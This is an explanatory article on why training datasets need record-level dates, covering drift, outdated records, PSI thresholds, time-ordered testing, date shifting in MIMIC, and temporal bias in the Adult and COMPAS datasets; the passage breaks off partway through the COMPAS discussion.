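# Recording when training data was collected: dates, drift and outdated records

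## Which dates a dataset has and what they make it possible to detect

Training data is the set of examples from which a machine-learning model learns, such as loan applications, X-ray images, web pages or court records. Many examples carry a label, which is the answer the model is to learn, such as whether a borrower repaid. A developer trains a model on examples from one period and uses it on cases from a later one. The model works well only if the later cases resemble the earlier ones, and often they do not. For example, a bank's customers change, a new disease fills hospital wards, or companies replace their directors.

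To check for such changes, the developer has to know when the data is from. A single example can have four or more dates, years apart, that are useful for different checks. A dataset-level date covers the whole collection ("gathered from 2015 to 2023"), while a record-level date belongs to one example. The datasheet, a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets, includes a question about the dataset-level date, but most methods for detecting that data has aged need record-level dates.

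### Four dates on one record

For example, someone writes a web page in 2015 that names the director of a company. A crawler, a program that downloads web pages in bulk, copies the page into a dataset in 2023. In 2024 an annotator adds to it the answer to the question "Who runs this company?", and in 2025 a developer trains a model on the text and the answer together.

The creation date, 2015, shows how old the claim is. The page is good evidence about who ran the company in 2015 and weaker evidence about every year since. Nothing in the copy can be newer than the collection date, 2023. If the site's owner edited the page, the collection date also determines which version the dataset holds. It is a poor guide to the age of the text, since crawlers collect old and new pages alike. If only the collection date survives, the claim looks eight years newer than it is.

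The label date matters because the annotator may have found the answer somewhere other than on the page. An annotator who copies the name from the text records the director of 2015, while one who checks a company register records the director of 2024. In the second case, the dataset pairs a text about one person with an answer about another, and without the label date a later user would take this for a mistake. The training date shows how old the record was when the model learned from it, which in this example was ten years. The record becomes a year more outdated with each year the model is used.

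A record can have more than four dates. *Temporal Specialization and Generalization* (Jensen and Snodgrass, 1994) describes how a fact gains dates as it moves between databases. When a manager gives an employee a raise, the raise has one date when it takes effect, another when the manager enters it into a workstation, and a third when the personnel department copies it into the central system. Training data gains dates in the same way when one dataset incorporates another.

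One date can sometimes substitute for the others. In Jensen and Snodgrass's example of a chemical experiment, temperature readings reach the database shortly after they are taken, so the storage date is close to the measurement date. For web pages, the lag may be a day for one page and eight years for another, so the storage date is not a reliable substitute.

### When a fact held and when someone stored it

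Database designers have a standard way of keeping such dates apart. *Temporal Patterns* (Fowler, 2005) uses a payroll example to explain why it is needed. An employee earns $100 a day from January 1, and on February 25 the company pays at that rate. On March 15 the payroll office learns that the rate had gone up to $211 on February 15. Its records now give $211 as the rate for February 25, but it still needs the old figure of $100 to explain the cheque to a tax inspector. On April 4 the office learns that the $211 figure was also wrong and that the rate had gone up to $255.

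So there are three answers, each the best available on some date. A database that overwrites old entries keeps only the last. If every entry instead has both the date the fact became true and the date someone recorded it, the database can return all three.

Data of this kind is called "bitemporal". *The Consensus Glossary of Temporal Database Concepts* (Jensen, Dyreson and colleagues, 1998) gives the usual names for its two dates. Valid time is "the time when the fact is true in the modeled reality", and transaction time is the period during which the fact is current in the database. The computer generates transaction times, and nobody can alter them afterwards, whereas valid times usually come from a person. Similarly, a crawler automatically records when it downloaded a page, but somebody has to find out when the page was written. The collection date is therefore the date a training dataset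 is most likely to have, but it is less useful than the writing date for judging the data's age.

Valid time also has an end, which the creation date doesn't record. If the director left in 2019, none of the four dates on the record shows it. A user may suspect from the creation date that the claim has expired, but needs an outside source, such as the company register, to confirm it.

Separate dates also help distinguish a change in the world from an error. *TGMS* (2026), which presents a bitemporal database for networks of facts, has one operation for each. "Retract" ends the period in which a fact held but keeps the fact for the earlier years. "Correct" closes an entry that was wrong and stores the replacement next to it. A curator would retract the entry for the director who left in 2019, and a model could still learn from the page who ran the company in 2015. If the page had the wrong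 name from the start, the curator would correct it, and the old version would not belong in the training data. In a dataset without dates, both cases appear only as a name that does not match the register.

### Drift and the outdated record

Drift is a change over time in the data as a whole. X stands for the inputs a model receives and Y for the outcome it has to predict. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) classifies drift in the usual way, by which part of the statistics of X and Y changes.

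- **The inputs change.** P(X), the distribution of inputs, moves, while any given input still leads to the same outcome as before. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give the example of a bank that built its credit model on mostly male applicants and now receives more applications from women.
- **The frequency of outcomes changes.** P(Y) moves. On the preprint server arXiv, the mix of subjects shifts over the years as some fields grow faster than others, so a program that sorts papers by subject faces new proportions.
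- **The relation between them changes.** P(Y|X), the probability of an outcome given the input, moves. A hairstyle that told a viewer the sex of a student in a school portrait from 1950 may tell the viewer little in a portrait from 1975.

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) points out that these types of drift overlap. Suppose the share of positive cases rises from 20% to 40%, while positive and negative cases each look the same as before. The odds of a positive go from 1:4 to 2:3, a factor of about 2.7. A record that had a 50% probability of being positive now has a 73% probability, so the relation between input and outcome has changed along with the frequency. The odds change by the same factor for every record, so a developer who knows both frequencies can correct for the change.

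An outdated record, by contrast, is a single record that was true when someone created it but no longer is. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured how common these are in five question sets used to test language models. They picked out the questions whose answers change over time, looked up the current answers on the web, and compared them with the stored ones. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the stored answers no longer matched. One set, released in 2023, still gave China as the most populous country, which is now India. Their lookup was right in about 90% of the cases they checked by hand, so the lower figures in particular are approximate. Age alone does not explain the spread, since the sets with the highest and lowest shares both came out in 2019.

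When the reference answers in a test are outdated, correct responses are scored as wrong. GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, gave the current answer and was marked wrong on 17% to 24% of these questions, depending on the set. A model trained on the same records would learn the old answers.

Drift can occur without any record becoming outdated. A portrait from 1950 still accurately shows a student in 1950, however much fashion has changed since. Records can also become outdated without drift. For example, companies may replace directors at a steady rate and describe them in the same kind of prose every year, so that the dataset's statistics stay the same while the names in it go out of date. A user who monitors only for drift would miss these outdated names.

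### Comparing two years

Suppose half of a dataset's records are from 2015, when 20% of cases were positive, and half are from 2023, when 40% were. Someone who receives the dataset without dates sees only the overall rate of 30%, which doesn't match the rate in either year.

The error also affects measures of model performance. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) notes that accuracy and precision both depend on the share of positive cases, so they can change even when the classifier stays the same. For example, a classifier might catch 80% of positives and wrongly flag 10% of negatives. If 200 of 1,000 records from 2015 are positive, it flags 160 true positives and 80 false ones, for a precision of 67%. If 400 of 1,000 records from 2023 are positive, it flags 320 and 60, for a precision of 84%. Precision on the pooled data is 77%, which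 again describes neither year.

A date range for the whole dataset does not help here, because "2015 to 2023" is compatible with a proportion that stayed at 30%, rose from 20% to 40%, or fell. The Alan Turing Institute's *Datasheets for Datasets* recommends documenting temporal coverage so that operations teams can detect drift. Coverage does let them see when a new case falls outside the period of the training data, but even a full count of records per year does not show what changed between years. Cerqueira and colleagues wanted to insert drift at known points in real data, so they first removed any existing drift by shuffling the records into random order. This indirectly shows that drift over the collection period cannot be detected in a dataset that has no dates and is in no particular order.

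With dates on the records, a user can put a number on the difference between the two halves. Banks commonly use the population stability index (PSI) for this. The user divides the data into categories, takes the share of each category in the older data (p) and in the newer data (q), and adds up (q − p) · ln(q/p) over all categories. For the example:

(0.40 − 0.20) · ln(0.40/0.20) + (0.60 − 0.80) · ln(0.60/0.80) = 0.139 + 0.058 ≈ 0.20

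Growing and shrinking shares both add a positive amount to the index, so the changes cannot cancel out. An index of zero means the shares are identical.

Now let a new batch arrive with 40% positives. The result depends entirely on which older data the user is able to isolate.

| Older data | Share of positives | PSI against the new batch |
|---|---|---|
| Records from 2015 | 20% | 0.20 |
| All records, undated | 30% | 0.04 |
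| Records from 2023 | 40% | 0 |

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the index and its usual thresholds to a 1994 book by Lewis. Below 0.10 no action is necessary, from 0.10 to 0.25 the bank should investigate, and above 0.25 it may have to rebuild the model. The undated comparison falls below 0.10, so the bank would take no action. The user with dates learns that the 2015 half no longer fits and that the 2023 half fits perfectly, which also suggests what to do next.

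The thresholds have little justification. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objects that people apply them without considering how often they raise false alarms or miss real changes. Practice also varies. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, gives 0.2 as the common threshold in industry. By that rule, the example's unrounded value of 0.196 does not count as drift, even though positive cases have doubled.

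Sample size is a bigger problem. When nothing has changed, chance produces an average PSI of roughly the number of categories minus one, divided by the number of new records. With two categories and 500 records that is 0.002, so a value of 0.196 is certainly a real change. With ten categories and 50 records it is 0.18, so nearly the same value may be noise. In simulations by Potgieter and colleagues, the ten-category index passed 0.25 in about 24% of runs with no shift. With 500 records and a moderate shift, it passed 0.25 in 3 runs out of 10,000. They had set the true size of that shift at 0.10, so an accurate index should stay below 0.25, and their objection is really to the choice of threshold. They propose that the bank decide beforehand how large a shift in any category it can tolerate, such as five percentage points, and then derive the threshold from that and the sample size.

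*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) compared five detectors and found PSI to be sensitive but prone to false alarms. At the smallest shift tested, PSI detected 40% of the changes, compared with 30% for the next best method, and it raised an average of 1.6 false alarms, while the others averaged 0.4 or fewer.

Banks put up with all this because they would otherwise have to wait to see who defaults. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a bank accepts 100 customers, each with a 5% chance of default over the coming year. The bank can't compare the number of defaults with the expected five until the year is over, but it can compute the PSI of the applicants' incomes on the day they apply.

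### Testing in time order

Dates also let developers test how well a model trained on older records performs on newer ones. In this time-ordered test, they train only on records from before a chosen date and test on records from after it. Developers usually shuffle their data instead, train on perhaps 70% of it and measure accuracy on the rest. With the two-year dataset above, the training and test parts would then each be half 2015 and half 2023. The model would be tested on the same mix of years it was trained on, so its score would be almost no guide to its accuracy in 2026.

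Holzinger and Colletti did this systematically. They cut a dataset into periods. For each period, they trained a model on all the data up to the end of that period, then tested it on every period. For the period in which training ended, they tested on held-out records, as in a standard test. The difference between that score and the average score on later periods is the loss from ageing.

One of their datasets consists of 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, and the model has to predict each student's sex. Their best image networks scored about 92.8% on the period in which training ended and about 79.0% on later years. A much cruder network scored 69.3% on the first period and lost only 7 points on later years. The features that make the strong networks accurate, such as fine detail around the eyes, are also the most tied to a particular era. The 14-point loss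 is an average over all later periods, some of them many decades after the cutoff, so it can't be read as a yearly rate.

On another task, sorting scientific papers from 2000 to 2025 into seven subjects, most models lost only about 3 points. This doesn't show that scientific topics hardly age, because every text model in the experiment was built on an existing language model. Many used RoBERTa, which was published in 2019 and had already learned the vocabulary of the later years, so even with a cutoff of 2005 these classifiers contained a component from 2019. Holzinger and Colletti name this as a reason for the small loss. A clean time-ordered test requires the dates of everything that went into the model, including parts that somebody else trained.

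Splitting a dataset by date into training and test halves requires label dates as well as creation dates. For example, a bank might grant a loan in 2018 that goes bad in 2021. If the cutoff is the end of 2019, sorting by creation date alone will always put that loan in the training half, so the model trains on an outcome that nobody knew at the cutoff.

### What still takes fresh labels

Data can differ between two years without the model becoming worse. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* reports that during the first wave of COVID-19, a detector that compared X-ray images and model outputs over time picked up a clear change, while the model's ability to rank patients correctly stayed about the same. For this reason, *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that an alarm should distinguish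 harmful shifts from benign ones, regardless of which statistics have changed.

The right remedy depends on what has changed. According to *What Changed?* (2026), retraining is right when the relation between input and outcome has changed. If only the inputs have changed, retraining is wasteful and sometimes harmful, and it is better to reweight the old records, adjust the decision threshold or collect more examples of the new kind of input.

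Sometimes a measurement changes even though the thing it is meant to measure has not. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a credit model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a warning sign. A new lender enters the market and makes a credit enquiry about everyone for a marketing campaign. Every customer now has one more enquiry and seems riskier, though nobody's finances have changed. Comparing the data by date would show when the jump happened, but the bank would have to investigate to find out why.

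The reverse case is worse because the inputs don't reveal it. Solozobov took 1.37 million loans from the lender Lending Club, covering 11 years, and altered them in several ways to see which monitors would react. The monitors tracked the applicants' features, the model's scores and how confident the model was, but not outcomes. Altering the features raised the PSI by as much as 1.84. When he altered only the outcomes, so that the same applicants defaulted at different rates, none of the monitors changed at all. This was certain to happen because the monitors didn't use outcomes, and Solozobov presents it more as a check on the logic than as a discovery. Dating the inputs can't reveal such a change, so someone has to obtain outcomes for recent cases and compare them with the predictions.

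According to Solozobov, those outcomes take 12 to 36 months to arrive in consumer credit and 30 to 180 days in fraud detection. A lender that measures its model's accuracy today is therefore using loans from one to three years ago. If it has kept each loan's creation date and label date, it can at least work out how old the data behind that measurement is.

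## Hospital records whose dates were altered to protect patients

Much of the research on machine learning in hospitals uses one database, MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), which holds records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its third version, MIMIC-III, covers about 58,900 admissions between 2001 and 2012. Every blood pressure reading and laboratory result in it has a date, but the makers of the database changed the dates so that nobody could use them to identify a patient. As a result, the database does not show which patients came first. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) lists studies that used the database to predict deaths, lengths of stay, treatments and billing codes. Without the order of the patients, all of those studies mixed patients from different years in their training and test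 data.

### How date shifting works

*MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (2016) describes shifting every date in a patient's record by a random offset drawn for that patient, so that all stays appear to take place between 2100 and 2200. The shift preserves the time of day, the day of the week and roughly the season. Patients older than 89 also got a false date of birth, and appear in the database with ages over 300.

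For example, suppose one patient enters intensive care in March 2003 and returns 40 days later, and another enters in March 2010. If the first patient's dates are shifted forward by 150 years and the second's by 110, the first patient's stays appear in 2153, still 40 days apart, and the second patient's stay appears in 2120. A researcher can still measure how quickly a drug lowered the first patient's blood pressure, or how soon patients come back, because both depend only on intervals within one patient's record. But the order of the patients is lost, and the second now seems to have come 33 years before the first, when she really came seven years after.

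Sorting the whole database by date therefore puts the patients in a more or less random order, so a user can't run a time-ordered test or compare the share of patients who died in 2003 with the share in 2010.

Despite the shift, one clue to a record's true year remains. In 2008 the hospital replaced its record system, CareVue, with MetaVision, which used different codes for the same measurements. Nestor and colleagues point out that anyone can tell from the data which system produced a record, and so whether it comes from before or after the change. This divides the database into only two periods.

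### What US privacy rules require

US hospitals must follow the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). The rule, in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, lets them share records for research in several ways.

The best-known method of de-identifying records is the "safe harbor". The hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers and "all elements of dates (except year)" directly related to a person, such as dates of birth, admission, discharge and death. For people over 89, it must also remove any year that would reveal their age. Later guidance from the US health department, which the law firm Hunton summarises in *HHS Publishes Guidance on How to De-Identify Protected Health Information*, confirms that no part of a date more specific than the year may stay in,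 and that the date of a laboratory test also counts as protected information.

Alternatively, the hospital can ask someone with statistical expertise to determine and document that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. This route has no fixed list of things to remove. The hospital can also release a "limited data set", from which it removes names, addresses and identifying numbers but not dates. The recipient must sign a data use agreement, may use the records only for research, public health or health care operations, and must not try to identify or contact the patients.

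The safe harbor rule allows a hospital to publish the year of admission, so MIMIC-III hides more than the rule requires. Keeping the year and deleting the day and month would have satisfied the rule, but it would have destroyed the intervals between events, which intensive care research depends on. Publishing the true year next to the shifted dates would have preserved both the year and the intervals, but it would have risked revealing the real dates. If a patient's records change from 2005 to 2006 overnight, the second day was January 1, and every other date in the record can be worked out from that. Even when a stay doesn't cross into a new year, the year, weekday and season together leave only about 13 possible days.

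### Training on earlier patients and testing on later ones

Nestor and colleagues signed a limited data use agreement and obtained the true year of care for each patient. They selected 21,877 first stays in intensive care that lasted at least 36 hours. Their models used data from the first 24 hours of each stay to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care (7.4% did) and whether the stay would exceed three days (47.1% did). The inputs were 181 laboratory results and vital signs, plus sex and race.

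They compared four kinds of model: a logistic regression, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and two neural networks for sequences, the LSTM and the GRU-D. They trained each model in three ways, always testing it on later years than those it was trained on. The first used only 2001–2002 for training and tested on every later year. The second trained on the year just before each test year, and the third on all earlier years. For comparison, they also shuffled the years, as other researchers had.

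They measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows how far the AUROC for predicting death fell from 2003, the first test year, to the worst later year, for models trained on all earlier years.

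| Model | Original codes | Codes grouped by clinical concept |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The losses in the middle column come mostly from the new record system. Heart rate had the code 211 in CareVue and 220045 in MetaVision, so a model trained on code 211 received no heart rate data for patients after the change. Even with yearly retraining, most models did not recover quickly, likely in part because the old records still far outnumbered the new ones. Only the GRU-D began to improve once it had about two years of new data.

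For the right-hand column, the team merged the 181 codes by hand into 68 clinical categories, converted the values to common units and averaged them. The two heart rate codes became one input, and three ways of measuring blood sugar became another. For the length of stay, this merging reduced the random forest's loss from 0.10 to 0.03. Automatic methods did worse; grouping the codes by matching their descriptions to a medical vocabulary helped the logistic regression and the GRU-D somewhat, but not the other two models. The manual categories fit only this database, so another hospital would have to make its own.

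The 0.29 is therefore a poor estimate of how fast medical knowledge ages. A hospital that changed every code in its software would probably notice that its model no longer received any heart rates. The right-hand column is closer to the effect of changing patients and treatments, but it also overstates that effect slightly, because the worst of nine later years will be below average partly by chance.

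The comparison with shuffled data shows how much researchers who could not see the true years might overestimate a model's performance. With the original codes, the random forest scored 0.82 on shuffled data and an average of 0.76 in time order. With grouped codes it scored 0.86 and 0.85, so the shuffled result was only slightly too high. The other models had larger gaps with grouped codes. The LSTM scored 0.84 on shuffled data and 0.77 in time order, and the remaining two each scored about 0.04 lower in time order. Some of this difference may reflect the amount of training data rather than its age, because the shuffled models were trained on half of all stays, while the model for 2003 had only the first two years.

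### Three-year groups in MIMIC-IV

The next version of the database restored some information about the real dates. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes records from 2008 to 2019, and *Association of Albumin–Bilirubin (ALBI) Grade With 28-Day All-Cause Mortality* (Chen) uses a later release that runs to 2022. Each patient's dates are still shifted by a random offset, but each patient now also has an "anchor year" on the shifted calendar and the real three-year period it corresponds to.

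In Johnson and colleagues' example, a patient's anchor year is 2150 and the period is 2011–2013. Any stay dated 2150 in the database therefore took place between 2011 and 2013. Since the intervals are intact, a stay dated 2153 took place about three years later, between 2014 and 2016. The team added the periods so that researchers could account for changes in medical practice.

With these groups, a developer can train a model on patients from 2008–2010, test it on patients from 2017–2019 and be sure that the test patients came later. The developer can also compare death rates between groups, but can't tell when a change happened within a group's three years. Two large changes happened in 2014–2016. The hospital introduced a system that scans a barcode whenever a nurse gives a drug, and it moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the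 standard list of diagnosis codes. A model trained on the whole 2014–2016 group learns from records made before and after each change.

Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, wanted to compare single years, but the records gave only a three-year group for each admission. They estimated the year from that group, with a possible error of one year in either direction, so an admission from 2015 could be assigned to 2014. They then trained models on each of the 12 years to predict death in hospital and tested them on all 12.

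The years fell into two clusters, before and after the new diagnosis codes, and the change coincided with a loss of performance. The team had already merged the roughly 13,000 old and 68,000 new codes into broad common chapters. Grouping had removed most of the damage in Nestor and colleagues' experiment, but here the break remained. The misdated admissions probably make the break look more gradual than it was.

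MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV both include patients from 2008 to 2012, but patients have new identifiers in MIMIC-IV. A developer who trains a model on MIMIC-III and tests it on MIMIC-IV may therefore unknowingly test it on patients from the training data. To prevent this, Johnson and colleagues published a subset of MIMIC-III that contains only CareVue patients who do not appear in MIMIC-IV. Developers can train on these earlier patients and test on the later ones in MIMIC-IV.

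### When the ranking holds and the probabilities drift

The AUROC measures only whether a model ranks patients correctly. Doctors often act on the predicted probability itself, which can become inaccurate while the ranking stays good.

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) used records from US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals to build seven regression and machine learning models that predicted which patients would develop acute kidney injury during their stay. They trained the models on admissions from 2003 and tested them on each of the following nine years without updating them. How well the models ranked patients by risk hardly changed, and Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, put the AUROC at roughly 0.75 throughout. However,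 the predicted risks became too high.

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual outcomes. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 20% risk of a condition, about 20 of them should develop it. Suppose a model divides 200 patients into two groups, and better care later halves the number of injuries in both.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Injuries in the training year | Injuries nine years later |
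|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| 4% | 100 | 4 | 2 |

In the training year the predictions are exactly right. Nine years later they are twice as high as they should be, but patients in the first group are still five times as likely to be injured as those in the second, and the AUROC falls only from 0.69 to 0.68. If the hospital gives extra monitoring to everyone with a predicted risk above 15%, it now monitors 100 patients whose real risk is 10%, and someone who checks only the AUROC will not notice. A hospital that has outcomes from a recent year can keep the model and halve every prediction.

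The change in the veterans' hospitals was smaller. According to Van Calster and colleagues, the share of patients with kidney injury fell steadily from 7.7% to 6.2%. A model that kept predicting the old rate would predict 77 cases per 1,000 patients when 62 occurred. Davis and colleagues found a strong link between the falling rate and the growing overprediction. The regressions drifted further every year, while the error of the random forest and the neural network stayed small. That advantage may depend on the task. In *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (2017), Davis also predicted deaths within 30 days of admission, and one type of regression drifted about as little as the random forest on that task.

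A shuffled test would have hidden this drift, since the training and test halves would both have had an average rate of about 7%.

EuroSCORE is a model that estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues report its performance on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6% because patients were older and had more risk factors, while deaths had fallen to 2.8%. The overestimate grew from a factor of 1.4 to 2.7, but the AUROC showed no steady decline.

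Newer work mostly confirms the pattern. *Validation is not enough* (2026) followed several clinical systems after hospitals had begun to use them, and found that calibration worsened earlier and more than ranking did. It differs from Davis and colleagues on what accompanies the drift. Changes in the patients and in the frequency of outcomes were only weakly and inconsistently linked to it. Missing inputs, late data and changes in which measurements were available were more strongly linked. Both results may be right, since a live system depends on data arriving on time and a test on stored records does not. If so, hospitals should record when they changed their software and routines as well as the year of each record.

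*Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026) tested how the age of training data affects predictions in Hong Kong's public hospitals. The team trained the same type of model on each single year from 2008 to 2017 and tested every version on patients from 2018. For deaths, the AUROC was 0.852 with data from 2008, 0.878 with data from 2017, and highest with data from 2013, at 0.881. Using ten-year-old data therefore lowered the AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, by less than 0.03. The experiment did not measure whether the predicted risks of death were still correct.

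Models do not always rank cases as well on later data. *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections* (2025) predicted which hospital infections would resist every available drug. The AUROC was 0.924 on data from 2020–2023, with the years mixed, but 0.586 on data from 2024, when the share of fully resistant infections had fallen from 75.7% to 37.6%. The 2024 test set had only 60 cases, and the margin of error for its AUROC runs from 0.47 to 0.70, so the model may have been no better than guessing or may have kept moderate skill. Even 0.70 is far below the score on mixed years.

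### How much of the date a hospital has to hide

Exact dates in hospital records can identify patients even after their names are removed. If a local newspaper reports a car crash on May 3, and a database contains only one patient of the right age who arrived that evening with the right injuries, a reader can look up the rest of that patient's medical history.

Hospitals have several ways to handle the problem, and they differ in how much of the calendar survives.

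| What the hospital releases | Time within one patient's record | Order between patients |
|---|---|---|
| Year only | Years | By year |
| Shifted dates, as in MIMIC-III | Exact intervals | Before or after 2008, from the codes |
| Shifted dates and a period, as in MIMIC-IV | Exact intervals | To within about three years |
| True dates under a data use agreement | Exact | Exact |

Date shifting is also used outside the United States. *Benchmarking imputation methods on real-world clinical time series with simulated spatio-temporal missingness* (2026) notes that HiRID, an intensive care database from Bern, shifts dates separately for each patient. The study also used records from a German hospital but could not publish the raw data under EU and German privacy law. Researchers can request a pseudonymized version if they describe their project in detail.

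Most of the checks in this section don't need exact dates. Nestor and colleagues and Davis and colleagues both worked with years. Privacy and dating therefore conflict less than MIMIC-III makes it seem, and three-year groups already resolve much of the conflict. A restricted file that links each patient identifier in the public database to a true year makes more possible, and Nestor and colleagues published their code for researchers who have obtained such a file. A hospital could also publish its death rate for each calendar year and the dates on which it changed its record systems. Users could then correct predicted risks and explain sudden breaks without seeing a date from any patient's record. Days and months matter mainly when something changes within a year, as at the start of an epidemic.

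Under reporting guidelines for clinical prediction models, researchers only have to give dates for the whole dataset. *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis* (TRIPOD), a 2015 checklist, includes the start and end of patient recruitment and, where it applies, the end of follow-up. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with a 27-item checklist that covers machine learning and keeps this item. Researchers who shuffle MIMIC-III can truthfully report "2001 to 2012" and meet the requirement without knowing which patients came from which year.

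STANDING Together, an international project on health datasets, focuses on which groups of patients a dataset represents. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) present its 29 recommendations in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, and argue that if a dataset's documentation does not describe its limitations, users should count that as a limitation too. By the same reasoning, a dataset with shifted dates would need a warning that users cannot test whether a model still works on later patients.

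## Census, court and police records: how the collection period produces bias

Old hospital data can make predicted risks too high for patients in general. With census, court and police records, the collection period can also distort comparisons between groups, such as men and women or Black and white defendants. Researchers who study model fairness depend on those comparisons, and two of their most popular datasets have date-related problems.

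### What $50,000 meant in 1994

The first dataset, UCI Adult, describes 48,842 Americans by 14 attributes, including age, sex and race. The task is to predict whether each person earns more than $50,000 a year. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) counted more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness that used the dataset.

Adult's documentation gives its source as the "1994 Census database". This dates the data but doesn't identify the survey, because the US Census Bureau publishes several data products. Ding and colleagues searched more than 400 variables in the 1994 Current Population Survey for matches to Adult's columns, and used them to rebuild a slightly larger version of the dataset with 49,531 people. The rebuilt version includes each person's actual income, whereas Adult records only whether it was above or below $50,000.

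In 1994 the median income was $26,000, and about 76% of people earned less than $50,000, compared with 88% of Black people and 89% of women. A program that predicted "below $50,000" for everyone would be right about nearly nine in ten Black people and women. A standard model trained on the Adult dataset was right about 85% of all people, 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women. Its accuracy was higher for Black people and women because few of them earned $50,000 or more, but someone who didn't know the incomes of 1994 might conclude that the model works especially well for them.

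Because they had actual incomes, Ding and colleagues could move the income threshold and see whether conclusions about fairness changed. They tried thresholds from $6,000 to about $70,000 and measured two common fairness criteria. Demographic parity requires the model to predict a high income for the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires it to correctly predict a high income for the same share of each group's high earners. They then applied three methods for reaching demographic parity. One changes the data before training, another adds a constraint during training, and the third adjusts the model's decisions afterwards.

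The results depended heavily on the threshold. The methods reduced accuracy much more at thresholds near $25,000, close to the median income, than near $50,000. Violations of equal opportunity grew steadily as the threshold rose with the method that works during training. At high thresholds, so few people counted as high earners that the margins of error made the methods hard to compare. A researcher who used only Adult could therefore report that fairness methods reduce accuracy only slightly, but that finding would depend on where $50,000 fell among 1994 incomes.

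The same $50,000 threshold has since moved down the income scale. In the dataset that Ding and colleagues built from a 2018 survey, only 63% of people earned less than that. Adult's labels are still correct for 1994, so they are not outdated in the way that an old company director's name is, but "more than $50,000" now describes a much less exclusive group. A user who knows the collection date can expect this change, but correcting for it also requires the actual incomes, because a different threshold can't be applied to data that records only whether each person earned more than $50,000.

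### Models trained in one year and used in another

Ding and colleagues' replacement datasets come from the American Community Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. They cover five prediction tasks: income, employment, public health insurance, commuting time and whether a person has moved house. Each task has 255 datasets, one for each state and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018. A user can change the year and keep the state the same, or the reverse.

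To predict income, the team trained models on nationwide data from 2014 and tested them on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, and the violation of demographic parity stayed almost constant. A model adjusted to satisfy parity in 2014 still satisfied it four years later. The results were much less predictable when the team moved models between states. Accuracy and fairness could improve or worsen, and a model that satisfied parity in one state could fail to in another.

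This is some evidence that fairness measures change more slowly over time than accuracy does. But the experiment covered only four years, and the US economy grew in each of them. It doesn't show what would happen to a model over the 24 years between Adult and the 2018 survey, or through a recession.

Later researchers have made limited use of the survey's different years. *ShapShift* (2026), which presents a method for explaining why a model's average prediction differs between two datasets, compared 50 random pairs of state-year samples, such as Texas in 2015 and Michigan in 2017. Only 510 of the 32,385 possible pairs compare two years of the same state, so a random draw of 50 contains fewer than one on average, and almost all the differences tested involve geography. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) used 120 tasks from the survey, all from 2018, plus 12 from other sources.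 *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) trained a model on Californians from 2018 and tested it on 11 other states from that survey, and it still included the original Adult dataset.

The replacement for Adult, a 1994 dataset, is itself eight years old, and many users treat it as a single snapshot. Its standard income task keeps the $50,000 threshold so that it can substitute for Adult, although Ding and colleagues offer versions with other thresholds.

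### A two-year cutoff that applied to only some defendants

The second popular dataset comes from a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into COMPAS, a score that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. ProPublica obtained scores for 11,757 people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed before trial in 2013 and 2014. It collected their criminal records up to April 1, 2016, and counted a new arrest within two years of the score as reoffending, or recidivism.

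According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the journalists removed everyone for whom they had less than two years of information, which left 7,214 people. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that they had done this only for people who did not reoffend. The error arose as follows:

1. The criminal records end on April 1, 2016, so only people who received their score by April 1, 2014, had a full two years of follow-up.
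2. Suppose a defendant received a score in October 2014 and had no new arrest. After 18 months of follow-up, nobody could know whether this person would get through the full two years, so ProPublica correctly left the person out.
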